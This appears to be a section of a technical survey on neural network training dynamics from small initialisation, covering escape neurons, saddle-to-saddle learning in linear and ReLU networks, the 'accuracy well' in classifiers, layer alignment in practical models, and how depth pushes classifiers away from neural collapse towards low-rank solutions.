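Suppose a hidden unit in a network with one output has all its weights at zero, and we change its incoming weights to δv, where v is a unit vector, and its outgoing weight to δ or −δ. To leading order, the loss changes by plus or minus δ² times the sum of error times v · x over all examples with v · x > 0. If this sum is non-zero for some v, one of the two signs lowers the loss at second order, just as in the two-weight model. Wu, Şimşek and Ged call such a unit an escape neuron. Their full definition also covers some units with non-zero incoming weights.

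They proved that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum, and that in networks with a single output, no local minimum has escape neurons. At every other stationary point, the loss falls with the square of the distance along some path, so these points resemble strict saddles.

The balance law limits which saddles training can approach. When the initial weights are vanishingly small, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights stay equal in norm. With one output, an escape neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights must be zero too. Training can therefore leave a later saddle only by growing units that are still tiny, not by splitting a group of aligned units, which is possible in some other models.

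In their example, a ReLU network with 50 hidden units was trained on five data points, starting from weights of size 5 × 10^(−6). Most of the active units first turned towards a few shared directions. One group then grew and ended the first plateau after about 42,000 steps, and a second group ended the next one after about 152,000. The third plateau was a local minimum because the only tiny units left were dead ones, which output zero on every example and so receive no gradient. Linear networks cannot run out of usable units in this way, because a linear unit is never dead.

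### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

A deep linear network leaves the origin with every layer close to rank one. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, asked whether this also holds for ReLU networks. They looked for the weight direction in which the loss falls fastest near the origin, with the squared length of the weight vector fixed at L, the number of layers.

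The first part of the argument is that a fast escape limits how much the layers can shrink the signal. A weight matrix of Frobenius norm one can pass on a rank-one signal without shrinking it, but it must shrink a signal that spreads over several directions. Let r be the norm of the inputs times the norm of the output gradients, divided by the escape speed. For each layer, take the share of the signal's squared singular values that lies outside the strongest direction. These shares add up to at most 2 log r over all layers. If r = 2 and the network has 100 layers, at most 13 layers can have a share above 10%.

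The budget does not determine which layers are the exceptions. Bantzis and colleagues proved that once the signal is close to rank one and non-negative, all later layers of the best escape direction are also close to rank one, so the exceptions must come early in the network. Their main theorem bounds the share in layer ℓ by a constant times 1/√ℓ, for both the weight matrix and the relative effect of ReLU on the signal. Deep layers therefore behave almost like linear layers of rank one. However, the constants are so large that for r = 2 the bound falls below 100% only from about layer 450. The theorem thus describes a trend with depth but does not constrain networks of ordinary size.

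They also give an example in which the first layer has rank two. Eight points lie evenly on a circle, with output gradients that alternate between +1 and −1. A network whose layers all have rank one computes a single ReLU unit, which can respond to only half the circle, and its best escape speed is 0.414. With four units in the first layer, a three-layer network can respond to two opposite points at once and reaches an escape speed of 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks found this faster direction more often.

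A linear network cannot learn anything from these eight points. The gradients sum to zero when multiplied by the inputs, so the zero map is already the best linear fit and the origin is a global minimum. For the ReLU network, the origin is a saddle. The strongest mode of the input–output correlation therefore does not in general predict how a ReLU network escapes the origin, or whether it can.

On MNIST, Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network from small initial weights and saw two saddles. After the first, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct than in a four-layer network, so ReLU networks may need depth as well as small initial weights to learn in clear stages.

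The theorem covers only the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later escapes raise the bottleneck rank one step at a time. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number of intermediate values through which it can be computed. A proof would have to show that approximately rank-one layers stay that way until the next saddle. The full balance law guarantees this in linear networks, but it doesn't hold in nonlinear ones. Gradient descent may also miss the best escape direction, since finding it is NP-hard even for shallow networks.

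### Saddles inherited from narrower networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proposed a mechanism for the later saddles that does not depend on rank. They describe a layer as a sum of interchangeable units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best fit, and we add a second unit with all weights at zero. The wider network computes the same function and all its gradients are still zero, so the narrow network's solution is a critical point of the wide one, and usually a saddle. With ReLU, splitting the first unit into two proportional copies also gives a critical point. In a linear network, the new unit can be any suitable combination of the existing ones.

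The wide network can also keep behaving like a narrow one while it trains. Two units with identical weights stay identical because they receive identical gradients. A zero unit stays at zero, proportional ReLU units stay proportional, and linearly dependent units in a linear network stay dependent. If training leaves a saddle close to one of these configurations, it approaches the best fit with one more effective unit. The solutions then gain rank in linear networks, kinks in ReLU networks, kernels in convolutional networks and heads in attention models.

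Zhang, Saxe and Latham found two reasons why training stays close to such configurations. In two-layer linear networks, the strongest mode outgrows the others, so all units line up with it. In models that are quadratic in a unit's incoming weights, such as attention without softmax, one unit outgrows the others. For example, if two units start at 0.01 and 0.008 and grow according to dv/dt = v², the second has reached only 0.038 when the first reaches 1. Under dv/dt = v, it would have reached 0.8. The order in which modes grow in linear networks depends on the data, while the order in which units grow in quadratic models depends on their random initial weights.

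Simulations confirmed two predictions that follow from this difference. Extra hidden units hardly change the loss curve of a linear network, but extra heads shorten the plateaus of linear attention because they bring the largest starting values closer together. When all modes have the same strength, a linear network has only the first plateau, while linear attention keeps its later ones.

They also started linear networks from large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation. The loss fell immediately, then went through plateaus. Learning in stages therefore requires starting near weights that make the network effectively narrow, and the origin is only one such point. Increasing the scale of ordinary random weights moves the start away from all such points and gradually shortens the plateaus.

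The results about critical points hold at any depth, but the analysis of training covers only two-layer models that are polynomial in the weights. This excludes ReLU networks, for which the paper shows simulations. The paper states that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. A tanh network also develops rank-one weights near the origin, but proportional tanh units do not stay proportional once the signals grow.

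### The accuracy well

A classifier predicts the class with the highest output score, so its accuracy depends on the direction of its outputs, not their size. Accuracy can therefore change greatly while a network is still near the origin and the loss looks flat. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found in *The Accuracy Well* that accuracy often rises early, collapses, and recovers much later.

The two-layer linear network shows why. Assume that the inputs have equal variance in all directions, and measure time in suitable units. Averaged over random small starts, the end-to-end map is then proportional to

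Σ_j sinh(2 s_j t) u_j v_j^T,

where s_j, u_j and v_j are the strengths and directions of the target's modes. For small t, sinh(2 s_j t) is about 2 s_j t, so the map is a tiny copy of the whole target and classifies equally well. Later the strongest mode takes over. With strengths 2 and 1, the ratio between the two modes is 2.04 at t = 0.1 and about 400 at t = 3.

A rank-one map can predict at most two classes. Its scores are always a multiple of the same vector u_1, so the predicted class is the one with either the largest or the smallest entry of u_1, depending on the sign of the multiple. With ten classes of equal size, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%. Accuracy recovers when the network learns the other modes and the loss finally falls.

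For two-layer networks, Gusev and colleagues proved that accuracy first equals that of the full target map and later that of its strongest modes. During both stages, the output and the change in loss tend to zero. The theorem takes the starting scale to zero and then the width to infinity. It also requires a gap between the strongest modes and the rest, and clear winners among the class scores. Accuracy has a well whenever the full map classifies better than its strongest modes, as it consistently did on the standard image datasets they checked.

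The most extreme case studied is a random map, which assigns each of p inputs to one of p classes at random. A class that n inputs share forms a mode of strength √n, so common classes grow faster. In the limit where p and the width grow together, accuracy approaches 100% during training and then falls to 0. The average map still gives the right answers, but the fast modes amplify random fluctuations, which drown out the slow modes. If the width exceeds about 0.63p, the number of classes that occur, accuracy later returns to 100% and stays there.

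| Linear network | Target | Proved path of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | One that the best linear fit classifies perfectly | Never falls |
| Two layers | Random map | Near 100%, near 0, then 100% |
| Two layers | Permutation (each class used once) | Rises to 100% and stays |
| Three or more layers | One strongest mode | Full-target accuracy, then rank-one accuracy |

With one layer, the map moves in a straight line from its initial value to the best fit. If that fit classifies 90% of the examples correctly, accuracy cannot drop by more than 10 percentage points. A permutation has modes of equal strength, so no mode dominates, and accuracy reaches 100% even if the network is too narrow to fit the data exactly.

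The result for deeper networks relies on the escape theorem of Jacot and colleagues, so with four or more layers it is also guaranteed only with probability at least one half. Gusev and colleagues proved the recovery only for balanced weights that start aligned with the target.

The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. Accuracy climbed while the loss hardly moved, then dropped into a well that was deepest at about the time the loss began to fall. ReLU networks on MNIST showed this well in each of five random runs. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed it too, with training and test accuracy rising and falling together. A smaller initialisation separated the phases more clearly, while a large one made accuracy rise more steadily. Wider networks generally had a better early classifier and a deeper well. On MNIST the well appeared with SGD, with and without momentum, and with Adam,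 though it was shallower with Adam.

In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on MNIST, the share of hidden units that contributed to the scores and the variety of predicted classes both fell sharply near the bottom of the well. This fits the explanation for linear networks, but nobody has proved that the explanation holds for ReLU networks.

A small initialisation is not enough to produce a well. Two-layer linear networks that learned a permutation showed no well, and neither did a single-layer linear model of MNIST. Three-layer linear networks did show one on permutations. The theory does not explain this because it requires a single strongest mode, which a permutation lacks. In some narrow networks that learned random maps, the early classifier was more accurate than the final one, even though the final loss was much lower. The classifier can therefore change while the loss curve is flat near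 the origin, and the end of the plateau can be a bad time to stop training.

### Do the layers of practical networks align?

The singular-value equation for linear networks depends on balanced layers sharing their singular directions. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on the image classifier VGG, an image-generating UNet, an LSTM for speech recognition and a Transformer language model. Large singular values grew faster than small ones, the effective rank of the weight matrices fell, and the top singular directions settled well before the end of training. But neighbouring layers aligned only weakly, and Yunis concludes that the rank falls by a different mechanism from the one in the theory.

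In the thesis, weight decay also made the rank fall further in all the architectures and sometimes increased the alignment. Networks trained on random labels ended with a higher rank than those trained on true labels, and only the networks trained on true labels showed some alignment between layers.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures alignment differently, by comparing the Jacobians of neighbouring blocks (the derivatives of each block's output with respect to its input) in the trained language models Llama, OLMo and Gemma. The overlap between the Jacobians' 64 strongest singular directions was close to chance level throughout training, with a possible exception in the middle layers of OLMo. A Jacobian also depends on the activations, so this is only indirect evidence about the weights.

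Weak alignment is consistent with the theorems about small initialisation. Yunis took the training settings from existing work, which did not choose them to start near the origin, and ReLU networks conserve only the diagonal part of the balance law. However, weak alignment means we can't infer from a falling rank that a network has passed through a series of saddles, because weight decay alone could have lowered the rank.

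### When a small start gives the wrong rank

Low rank helps in matrix sensing because the true matrix has low rank. In classification with K equally common classes, however, the K − 1 directions that separate the classes are equally important. Trained classifiers often reach neural collapse, where the angles between the classes' average features are equal and as large as possible, which requires a rank of K − 1.

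Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth: From Neural Collapse to Softmax Codes*, modelled the last layers of a classifier as a product of matrices whose first factor is the features themselves. This model is a deep linear network with perpendicular inputs. They trained it without weight decay on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. This loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the question is which direction they take.

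For a special initialisation that keeps the singular directions fixed, each mode near the origin follows the singular-value equation for a fully observed target. All modes have the same strength and differ only in their starting sizes. With three or more factors, the modes that start larger pull ahead. The slower modes would catch up under squared error, but under cross-entropy the gradient shrinks as the network classifies the examples correctly, so they may never catch up.

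A larger initialisation gives the modes less time to separate. In simulations with 16 classes and four factors, the effective rank after training rose with the initialisation scale. At a fixed small scale, the effective rank fell with depth, from 15 for two factors towards 4 for the deepest models. It rose with width, because wide random layers give all modes nearly the same initial growth and push training towards neural collapse.

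Neural collapse has the largest margin (the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score) when the size of the end-to-end map is fixed, but a low-rank solution can have a larger one when the size of the weights is fixed, because its size shrinks less as the factors are multiplied. If four factors each have Frobenius norm one and spread it evenly over nine directions, as neural collapse does for ten classes, the product has norm 0.037. With four directions it has norm 0.125. The low-rank network makes more confident predictions, but it separates the classes less well relative to the size of its scores. Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is not the best solution for a fixed weight size with three factors and at least six classes, or with four or more factors and at least four classes, although it remains a local optimum.

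In the limit of infinite depth, the best solution of a natural symmetric type has rank two and places the classes evenly around a circle. With ten classes, neighbouring classes are 36 degrees apart, compared with about 96 degrees under neural collapse.

They also trained ResNet-20 image classifiers with extra ReLU layers at the end, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effective rank of the average class scores fell as they added layers and rose as they widened them. Across 45 MNIST models, a lower rank generally went with worse test accuracy. These experiments varied depth and width but not the starting scale, so the evidence that scale affects rank comes from the linear model.
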